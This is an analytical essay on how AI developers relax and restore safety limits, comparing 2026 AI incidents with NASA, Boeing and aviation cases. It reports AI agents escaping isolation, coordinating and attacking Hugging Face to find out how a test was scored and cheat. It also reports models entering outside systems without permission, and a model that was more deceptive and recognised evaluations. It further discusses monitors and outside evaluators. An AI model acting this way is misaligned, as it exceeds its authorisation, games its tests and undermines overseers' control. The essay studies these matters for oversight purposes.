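Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept all models of that class from the public, partly because Mythos was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of that class. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

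Two months is a short time, and Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to feel confident because it filed confidentially to go public in the same month. Even so, it replaced one safeguard with others, setting its misuse detectors conservatively and continuing to restrict the version without them. It also later held back products on the same grounds. Amodei said in November, according to CyberScoop, that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. A release rule is more credible if it has sometimes delayed a release. However, the judgment that the relaxation was justified is provisional, because outsiders have seen little of the evidence that the detectors work.

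The release also brought a new limit. Anthropic wrote in the system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, that the model would silently pass some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker one. A researcher might therefore get poor results without knowing why.

Researchers objected to the secrecy, and some objected to the limit itself. Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, who argued that a leading company that wants to slow AI's improvement of AI should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, so that the frontier stands still while others catch up. Anthropic did the opposite, which he said would let it keep advancing and increase its lead. Howard doesn't want to slow AI research, and his rule would stop the frontier only until another company overtook the leader. But he was right that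 the restriction slowed Anthropic's competitors and not Anthropic.

Within days, Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and began telling users every time it switched them to the weaker model. It kept the restriction itself. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic pointed out that its terms already prohibited customers from building competing AI systems, and added that it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. The change slightly weakens the limit, because determined users who see the switch know to try different wording, but it also lets honest users complain when the limit affects them by mistake.

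Competition does not push a company to relax a limit that hampers its rivals, such as Anthropic's June restriction. The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November restricts its own research, so how long the company keeps that rule will be a better test of its restraint than the June restriction was.

### Limits that users loosen

A limit can weaken without the developer changing it if users decide how far it applies. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks permission before it changes files or runs commands, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. According to data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users did this in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did it in more than 40%.

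The agent's longest stretches of work without a pause also grew, from less than 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. They grew fairly steadily and did not jump whenever Anthropic released a better model, which suggests that users' trust was growing as well as the models' ability.

Success pressure may partly explain this, but the experienced users were still paying attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This replaces one safeguard with another, but stepping in can't undo a deletion that has already happened. Some of the difference may also arise because people who have a bad experience early on are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

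The users' experience is evidence about the next session, since many of their past sessions resemble it, but it is weaker evidence about rare disasters. By the formula for clean records, 750 sessions without a disaster rule out only rates above about 0.4% per session. At that rate, the next 750 sessions would bring three disasters on average.

### A threshold declared early

One recent change went the other way. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if the company can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9).

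On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It relied on its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, because its current models had not shown such a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the filing. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the third version, it declared the threshold met, although in the system card for Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, it had judged that this model did not meet it.

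Acting on expectations is the opposite of what NASA did with its O-rings. A company that waits for test scores to show that progress has accelerated will always act late, because the research behind those scores is already finished. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

The declaration may still have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards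 thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. An estimate 1.5% below the threshold can hardly settle the matter, because nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. The evidence that Anthropic had crossed it by the autumn is stronger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, concluded four days before the announcement that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

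Anthropic had also revised the threshold in April and July, each time to clarify it. The July version makes explicit that AI does not meet the threshold merely by offsetting a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These revisions may have been honest attempts at precision, but outsiders have reason to worry when a company keeps redefining a threshold it is approaching.

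If Anthropic meets the threshold, it must do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and use AI to search them for threats. It must also test its models' alignment systematically and get better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find flaws. It would have to delay only if it also had a clear lead, or if every competitor with a highly capable model had strong safeguards and Anthropic's were weaker.

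Yet Anthropic did slow down a little. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the October filing as saying that the company would not hold back unless the whole industry did. A month later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Anthropic weakened its written rule in February, but its behaviour in November was stricter than the rule required. The delay is worth having, but it is voluntary, so the company can end it without breaking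 any promise.

### What outsiders cannot see

Six of the nine rows in the table concern Anthropic, partly because it publishes a log of changes to its policy, with reasons, and reports where it failed to follow its own rules. A developer that revised its limits quietly would appear in fewer rows, and one that never set any limits would not appear at all. The table therefore can't show which company's limits have eroded most.

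Published policies are also only a small part of what restrains an AI system. Companies decide how sensitive a misuse detector should be, how much an internal agent may do without supervision, and which tests they can skip before a launch. Rasmussen's account of drift is mostly about everyday choices like these, which rarely become public. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". It proposes to publish how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Regular figures on oversight would be especially useful because they could reveal a slow decline that people would miss by looking at any single decision.

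Even invited inspectors can tell the public only part of what they learn. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and if so, competition weakens outside scrutiny as well as the limits themselves.

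When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the later cases, companies mostly cited better safeguards, the limits of their tests or the behaviour of competitors. The public evidence therefore supports competitive pressure much better than success pressure. But a company that had grown complacent would be unlikely to give that as its reason. The Challenger commission could trace how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings because it had flight reviews, waivers and sworn testimony. Outsiders have no comparably complete record from an AI company.

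## What restores a limit, and how long the effect lasts

Safety margins and capability limits sometimes become stricter again, usually after a shock. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training, held back models and added safeguards, mostly after something had gone wrong at one of the two companies. It is too early to know how long these changes will last, but other fields have decades of evidence on how people respond to accidents and for how long.

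### What makes people tighten a limit

An organisation's own accident is the most dependable trigger for restoring a limit, because the people who want to proceed must once again prove that it is safe. After the Challenger disaster, NASA had to convince a presidential commission, Congress and the public that flying was safe, and it launched no shuttle for 32 months. But people can dismiss even an accident as a fluke. Boeing's 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after a second crash in March 2019.

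Someone else's accident provides much of the same information as one's own, but people can easily find a difference that makes it seem irrelevant. Germany treated Japan's 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster as relevant. Its government had extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors only months before the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima plant. After the disaster it closed eight of them that year, and the last three shut in 2023. Chancellor Angela Merkel said the disaster had changed her mind because it happened in a country as technologically advanced as Japan. France had the same information and kept its reactors. Germany also had a large anti-nuclear movement and important state elections within weeks of the disaster, so the accident probably had its effect partly by strengthening people who already wanted the limit.

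A near miss is a weaker trigger for restoring a limit because people can read it as a success, as the experiments by Dillon and Tinsley showed. Somebody also has to notice it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems without permission during tests. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026) reports that Anthropic had missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 test records. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records.

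A new measurement can restore a limit without an incident if the result is clear and the problem can be fixed. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier rechecked his design for the Citicorp tower in New York, which was already in use. He found that diagonal winds strained it more than he had thought, and that the builders had bolted joints he had planned to weld. According to Joe Morgenstern in The New Yorker (1995), LeMessurier estimated that a storm strong enough to topple the tower would come about once every 16 years if a power cut disabled the device that damped its swaying. Welders strengthened more than 200 joints within months. Later engineers have questioned whether the danger was that great, but the owners had a specific estimate of the risk and a known repair they could afford.

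Demands from outsiders work best when the outsiders can enforce them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and nobody died. The US Federal Aviation Administration then barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the aircraft a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. The near miss led to a limit that lasted 21 months, largely because Boeing could not lift it. The cap restricted Boeing less than it seems to have, because for much of that time other problems kept the company from building 38 a month anyway.

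### How quickly the lesson fades

Americans decide every year whether to renew their flood insurance, so coverage is a good way to track how long the lesson of a flood lasts. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher compared communities that had suffered a large flood with those that had not. In the year after a flood, about 9% more people than before had insurance. The increase then shrank steadily and was gone after about nine years.

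He also looked at communities that had stayed dry but received the same television stations as a flooded one. Insurance coverage there rose about a third as much as in the flooded community. People evidently learn something from seeing a nearby disaster on the news, though much less than from one in their own community.

Some fading would be reasonable, since each dry year is slight evidence that floods are rare. Suppose a town has flooded in 3 of the past 60 years, which suggests a yearly risk of 5%. If it floods again the next year, someone who knows the whole record will raise their estimate to 4/61, or about 6.6%. After nine dry years the estimate will be 4/70, or 5.7%, still higher than before the flood. If someone remembers only the last ten years, their estimate will jump from 0 to 10%, then drop back to 0 once the flood is more than ten years old. Gallagher found that people's behaviour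 fitted a model in which they forget older floods or never knew about them. The possibility that people never knew matters for AI companies, because an employee who joins in 2028 will not remember what happened in 2026.

Rocket makers seem to retain lessons for longer. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied the world's thousands of orbital launches since 1957. They estimated how an organisation's chance of failure on its next launch depended on its earlier failures and successes, giving less weight to older experience. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and the lessons from failures lost their value more slowly.

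The speed of that loss makes a large difference. If knowledge keeps 95% of its value each year, half is left after about 13 years. At 80% a year, half is gone in about three. (These rates are only illustrations.)

The two studies may have reached different results because people had to do different things to apply the lesson. An engineer who traces a lost rocket to a faulty valve can redesign the valve, and the new design stays in the drawings after everyone has forgotten the accident. A homeowner has to pay for insurance every year. A lesson built into equipment can therefore outlast the fear that produced it, while one that needs a new decision each year will probably fade as the fear does.

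Companies may also alternate between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied what happens after serious errors in the pharmaceutical industry. They argue that an error turns a company's attention to safety, and that attention gradually shifts back to other goals, such as innovation, until another error restarts the cycle. This resembles Rasmussen's account of safety campaigns, which work only while someone keeps up the pressure.

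Chance alone can make a company appear to learn from an error and later forget the lesson. If a company had a 20% chance of a serious error each year, regardless of its history, it would have an 80% chance of avoiding one in the year after each error, but would eventually have another. Evidence of what the company changed between errors is therefore more convincing than the dates of the errors alone.

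### Columbia

NASA's two shuttle disasters were 17 years apart. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Engineers asked for images of the wing from orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

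The foam had a history much like that of the O-rings. The shuttle's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could damage the spacecraft. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), foam came off on 65 of the 79 flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Each safe landing made the foam loss look more like a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a piece of foam dented one of the boosters. NASA flew twice more without establishing the cause, and on the second flight foam from the same part of the tank fatally damaged Columbia.

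Between the Challenger and Columbia disasters, the shuttle completed 87 flights without losing a crew. By the formula for clean records, that rules out only a loss rate above about 3.4% per flight. Over the decade before the Columbia accident, the programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power, and managers were under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. The board that investigated the accident concluded that several bad habits from before Challenger had returned, including too little concern about unexpected damage.

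Yet some of the changes NASA made after Challenger lasted. It redesigned the booster joint, and no joint failed dangerously on any of the 110 shuttle flights that followed. It also stopped using shuttles to launch commercial satellites, which removed some of the pressure to fly often. But over time NASA became less likely to treat any unexpected damage as a reason to stop. Although it had set up a new safety office, the board found that safety staff still depended on the programme they were supposed to check, and much of the board's advice addressed this weakness.

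The first shuttle flight after the Columbia disaster, in July 2005, lost a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound, which missed the spacecraft. NASA then stopped flying for almost a year, though it had kept flying in 2002 after foam dented a booster. Losing Columbia had led people at NASA to see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, where before they had seen only that no disaster had happened. The shuttles retired in 2011, so nobody knows how long this attitude would have lasted.

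### OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model working independently) and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the huge transcripts, though they say these agents were often unreliable. The broad outline is well supported, but the numbers are estimates.

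OpenAI had earlier chances to act. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May. In early July, after agents had overloaded a shared software service, security staff removed some exposed passwords, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. Within days the agents had found new ways to communicate. As at Quad Cities, the repair fixed the visible damage but not its cause. The managers who responded in July did not know what the other team had seen in May, an example of what Vaughan called structural secrecy.

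The attack itself had a much stronger effect. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then brought it back with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Most of the experiments it did run on Astra-class models between then and 6 August tested the new safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

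On 7 August a measurement gave OpenAI preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI tightened the limit further by requiring the model to run only in more secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that other models had been using roughly 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra-class models (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2). Astra-class models' share of the computing power for the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

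This limit clearly held back one class of models, but it hardly slowed the company. OpenAI draws the same lesson, noting that researchers found other uses for the computing power they could no longer use on Astra. Some of that other work may have been harmless, and some may have helped to build the next powerful model. Because researchers can redirect computing power in this way, a limit on one model is easier to accept but achieves less.

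OpenAI's largest planned run took longer to return. The company said on 18 August and again on 26 August that it was still on hold. On 28 August, 39 days after shutting down the training service, OpenAI restarted a large run, apparently the same one, under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI had not said in advance what evidence would be enough to restart, so outsiders cannot tell whether that evidence arrived in the last two days or had been building up for weeks.

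OpenAI kept the new safeguards after the pause. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitor after the incident specifically to catch this behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch something new.

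### A second pause and a shelved model

In September OpenAI paused again, delaying training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation, as Lotz reports. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), summarising TechCrunch's reporting, says that an agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites. At the end of November TechCrunch was still asking OpenAI whether the pause had ended.

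The second pause may have come so soon after the first because the August safeguards had left serious gaps. Or perhaps OpenAI had become quicker to stop, as NASA was in 2005, and would have carried on after a similar incident in the spring. Both explanations could easily be true.

On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is stronger evidence of a real limit than the July pause, because OpenAI stopped a scheduled release over test results, and no accident involving that model forced the decision.

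GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited about two to six weeks longer for a new model than OpenAI had planned. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's announcement, it did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Mowshowitz quotes the system card's finding that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If the model can recognise a test, its good scores are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

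GPT-6.2 Astra may have met OpenAI's standard, so the release does not show that OpenAI lowered it. To check, outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests and the pass mark OpenAI used in September. If the pass mark had changed by November, they would also need to know why.

### Anthropic and a rival's accident

Companies often see no reason to slow down at first when an accident happens elsewhere. Anthropic initially reacted this way to the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough.

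However, Anthropic had already slowed some work after its own incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each team had to meet security criteria before its members could go back. By 1 September most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. The criteria were a sensible precaution because engineers otherwise tend to drift back to product work as soon as the crisis feels over.

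Later that month Amodei argued for slowing the whole field, both because of the OpenAI incident and because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He warned against dismissing the attack because it hurt nobody or because it happened at another company. He thought a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and that every leading developer should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them". In the terms of the hurricane experiments, he described the near miss as a disaster that almost happened.

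On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary.

Amodei said that no incident caused the delay, which is compatible with his September essay if he meant incidents at Anthropic. The attack on Hugging Face had helped persuade him to slow down, but it is hard to say how much, because more than four months had passed since then, Anthropic had found faults in its own models, and its research was accelerating. Still, the case suggests that a rival's accident can influence a company that at first said it did not need to change.

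### Pauses and lasting changes

| Change | Main trigger | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models | Its own accident | Over after about two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest run | Its own accident; need for more evidence of alignment | Apparently restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI isolates and monitors training more strictly | Its own accident; the measurement of Astra | No sign that it has weakened |
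| OpenAI pauses its most capable models in September | Further incidents | End not announced |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | A successor on sale since mid-November |
| Anthropic pauses risky training environments | Its own incidents | Mostly resumed by September |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Precaution; a rival's accident among the stated reasons for slowing | In force until at least January |

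Most of these changes are short pauses. Restarting after a pause is not erosion if the company has fixed the fault, and NASA was right to fly again with a better joint. The lasting part of a reset is what stays in place after the restart. So far, that is mainly OpenAI's isolation and monitoring, and the stricter standard that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, if the company still applies it.

A standing requirement can also delay a company more than a single pause does. If new safeguards permanently slow its progress by 10%, it will be six weeks behind after 60 weeks, the same delay as a complete six-week stop, and twelve weeks behind after 120 weeks. A single pause delays progress by at most its own length, and usually by less, because researchers can use the time to improve the next model's design.

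That cost also puts such safeguards at risk. OpenAI's monitoring is like flood insurance, because the company has to keep paying for it, and each month without an incident makes the expense look less necessary. The isolated training environments are closer to the redesigned booster joint, although software is easier to alter. If OpenAI's resets fade as the older cases did, the monitoring should weaken first. The company might monitor fewer models, let staff take longer to respond to alerts, or raise the level of suspicion needed to trigger one. OpenAI could make these changes visible by publishing figures every few months, such as the share of training it monitors and how quickly staff respond.

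Another sign that a limit has lasted is that the standard still stops something after people have stopped thinking about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the attack, when memories were fresh and reporters were watching. A similar decision in 2028 would be much better evidence. Flood insurance took about nine years to return to its old level, and NASA's second disaster came 17 years after its first, so four or five months without obvious backsliding are very weak evidence. AI companies may also forget faster than homeowners, if lessons fade with the number of successful releases rather than the number of years.

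Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. His complaint is fair even if every decision so far was right, because when a company announces the start and end of a pause only after they happen, rivals cannot plan around it and nobody can catch the company ending it too early.

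### Whether a reset needs a disaster

Limits are sometimes restored without a disaster. The Citicorp tower was repaired before any collapse, and the owner of the Fort Calhoun reactor gave up its extra power because a flow meter was in doubt. In both cases, someone took a measurement seriously, and the remedy cost far less than the possible accident. Such resets are probably more common than the famous cases suggest, because successful repairs rarely make the news.

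AI companies have also imposed limits after a measurement, but it is harder to be sure that the measurement alone was enough. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its abilities, although Astra had not attacked anyone. But OpenAI did so only 18 days after discovering what its other models had done. The September decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also came during a run of incidents. People who have just experienced an accident may act on a test result that they would have disputed a few months earlier.

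Anthropic's policy change in February 2026, before any agents had broken into Hugging Face, gives some support to this suspicion. Anthropic raised its threshold for automated research after worrying test results, whereas a worrying measurement in August led OpenAI to tighten its limit. The comparison is only suggestive, because the companies used different tests and Anthropic was also rewriting its whole policy. A better test would be a case where a company gets an alarming result just before a valuable release, after a long quiet period in the field.

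## Designs that make a limit harder to relax

A developer can decide how a limit may be relaxed before it has any reason to relax it. Other industries have tried this in several ways. Some designs mainly resist pressure from success, because a year without incidents is not enough to meet their conditions. Others mainly resist competitive pressure, because rivals must follow the same rule.

### Release criteria fixed in advance

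An airliner with two engines must be able to reach an airport if one of them fails. *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the American limit on distance from an airport to 1936, when airlines had to show that they had landing fields at least every 100 miles. In 1953 the limit became 60 minutes' flying time with one engine out. Airlines crossing the Atlantic had to take indirect routes to stay within an hour of Iceland or Greenland, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

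Jet engines were far more reliable than piston engines, and airlines pressed for longer distances, which the FAA allowed in steps. Most of the steps in the table come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). The last comes from *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, a blog post by the flight company MiGFlug.

| Year | Maximum time from an airport | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours |
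|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 minutes | No set rate |
| 1977 | 75 minutes, in the Caribbean | No set rate |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | About 0.05 |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, in the North Pacific | As for 180 minutes |
| 2007 | 240 minutes or more, on certain remote routes | 0.01 |
| 2011 | 330 minutes, for the Boeing 777 | 0.01 |

Before the FAA approves an aircraft-engine combination, it normally wants 250,000 engine-hours of service. It studies the cause of each engine shutdown and lists the repairs that would prevent another. An airline also needs a year's experience with the aircraft before it may fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it may fly 180. The FAA keeps watching the shutdown rate worldwide and can withdraw an approval.

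These rules loosened the limit while making flights safer. Suppose each engine shuts down r times per hour, independently of the other. On a flight of H hours with a diversion of up to T hours, the chance of losing both engines is at most about

2rH × rT = 2r²HT.

For an eight-hour flight, this gives a risk of 8 in 100 million under the 120-minute rule, 2 in 100 million under the 180-minute rule and 0.9 in 100 million under the 330-minute rule. From the first rule to the last, the permitted diversion time nearly tripled, but the risk fell to about a ninth because the maximum allowed shutdown rate fell by four-fifths and the risk depends on the square of that rate.

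The criteria work because they count shutdowns, which are common enough to measure and rarely hurt anyone. Waiting for crashes would have taken far longer, and people would have died. In 250,000 hours, an engine with a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours should shut down about 5 times, and one with a rate of 0.05 about 12 or 13 times. The worse engine has only about a 1.5% chance of shutting down 5 times or fewer.

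The criteria also made competition useful, because a manufacturer that wanted longer routes had to build better engines. The FAA had once thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 actual rates were 0.01 or lower, and the FAA credits the rules with much of the improvement.

However, the calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently. In 1983 and 2001, twin-engine airliners ran out of fuel and lost both engines. Both landed safely, which the FAA called extremely lucky. Its 2007 rule required a low-fuel warning. The shutdown rate also leaves out failures in systems other than the engines. In January 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787, which it had already approved for 180 minutes, after batteries overheated on two of the planes.

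Manufacturers can also press for different criteria. Boeing wanted 180 minutes for the 777 on the day of delivery, before the aircraft had any service record. The FAA agreed, but required Boeing to show through extensive tests that the 777 was free of its predecessors' design flaws. European regulators held their own airlines to 120 minutes for the first year. The FAA's relaxation was arguably justified because the tests replaced the missing record, though tests can't reveal every fault that a year of service would.

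Utah is trying a staged release of an AI system that prescribes medication. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has allowed Nolla Health's system to prescribe acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions each day. After that, a physician checks a sample every week. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne.

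An earlier pilot in Utah lets another company's AI renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% of later ones at random.

Both pilots loosen supervision after a set number of cases, whereas the airliner rules also require a low enough failure rate. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. At 96%, the physicians would disagree with about 4 of the first 100 prescriptions, and a good release rule would specify beforehand whether 4 is acceptable. The case counts are also small. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 and about a 45% chance among the first 600. Those counts may be enough for acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm, but relying on them would be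 reckless for drugs that can cause fatal bleeding.

Unlike the airliner rules, the Nolla pilot has an expiry date. It ends on 5 October 2027, and the company will need a new decision to continue it. If nobody acts, the limit returns, whereas a permanent relaxation lasts until somebody makes the effort to reverse it.

### An authority that does not answer for the schedule

The investigators of the Columbia disaster wanted to take the power to relax technical rules away from the people who had to launch on time. They recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for the shuttle programme's costs or schedule. Only this authority could waive a technical requirement, and it would decide which events counted as anomalies. The power to classify anomalies matters as much as the power to grant waivers, because the programme had come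 to treat foam loss as routine maintenance.

NASA strengthened its independent engineers and safety staff, but its administrator could still overrule them. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might break off one part of the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch anyway. They did not appeal, since the crew could have waited on the International Space Station for rescue. The shuttle returned safely, though that doesn't show that Griffin was right. The objection reached the top of NASA and became public before the launch, unlike the requests for pictures of Columbia's damaged wing.

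The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the authority is not separate. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, because it lacks the staff and some of the specialised knowledge to do it all. For the 737 MAX it delegated most of the work to Boeing, which was losing orders to a new Airbus and wanted an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly with little extra training.

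Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's signal. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings later triggered the software in two crashes that killed 346 people and led regulators to ground the aircraft. In 2020, US House investigators cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did work on the FAA's behalf reported possible undue pressure.

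The 737 MAX case is better evidence about who should judge a design than about gradual erosion, because the software was new. The FAA later took back the job of certifying each finished MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing do this again, but only in alternate weeks. This is a sensible way to relax a limit, since the FAA can compare the aircraft it certified with those Boeing certified, and reverse the decision if Boeing misses more faults.

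In AI, the nearest counterpart to a separate authority is a team of outside evaluators who work inside a company. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every leading developer should give such a team employee-level access, and compared its members to the supervisors governments place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun this work. Evaluators may not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

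Access during development is valuable because many dangers arise before a model goes on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a finished model could have caught the attack on Hugging Face. A model still in internal use could also sabotage the training of its successor. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it is preparing to do this kind of evaluation, but the point about timing is correct.

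Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision, which the government requires and backs with large fines. Without that force, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent while sitting beside people who earn five times as much, because the evaluators will eventually apply for the same jobs.

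Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same research centre. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

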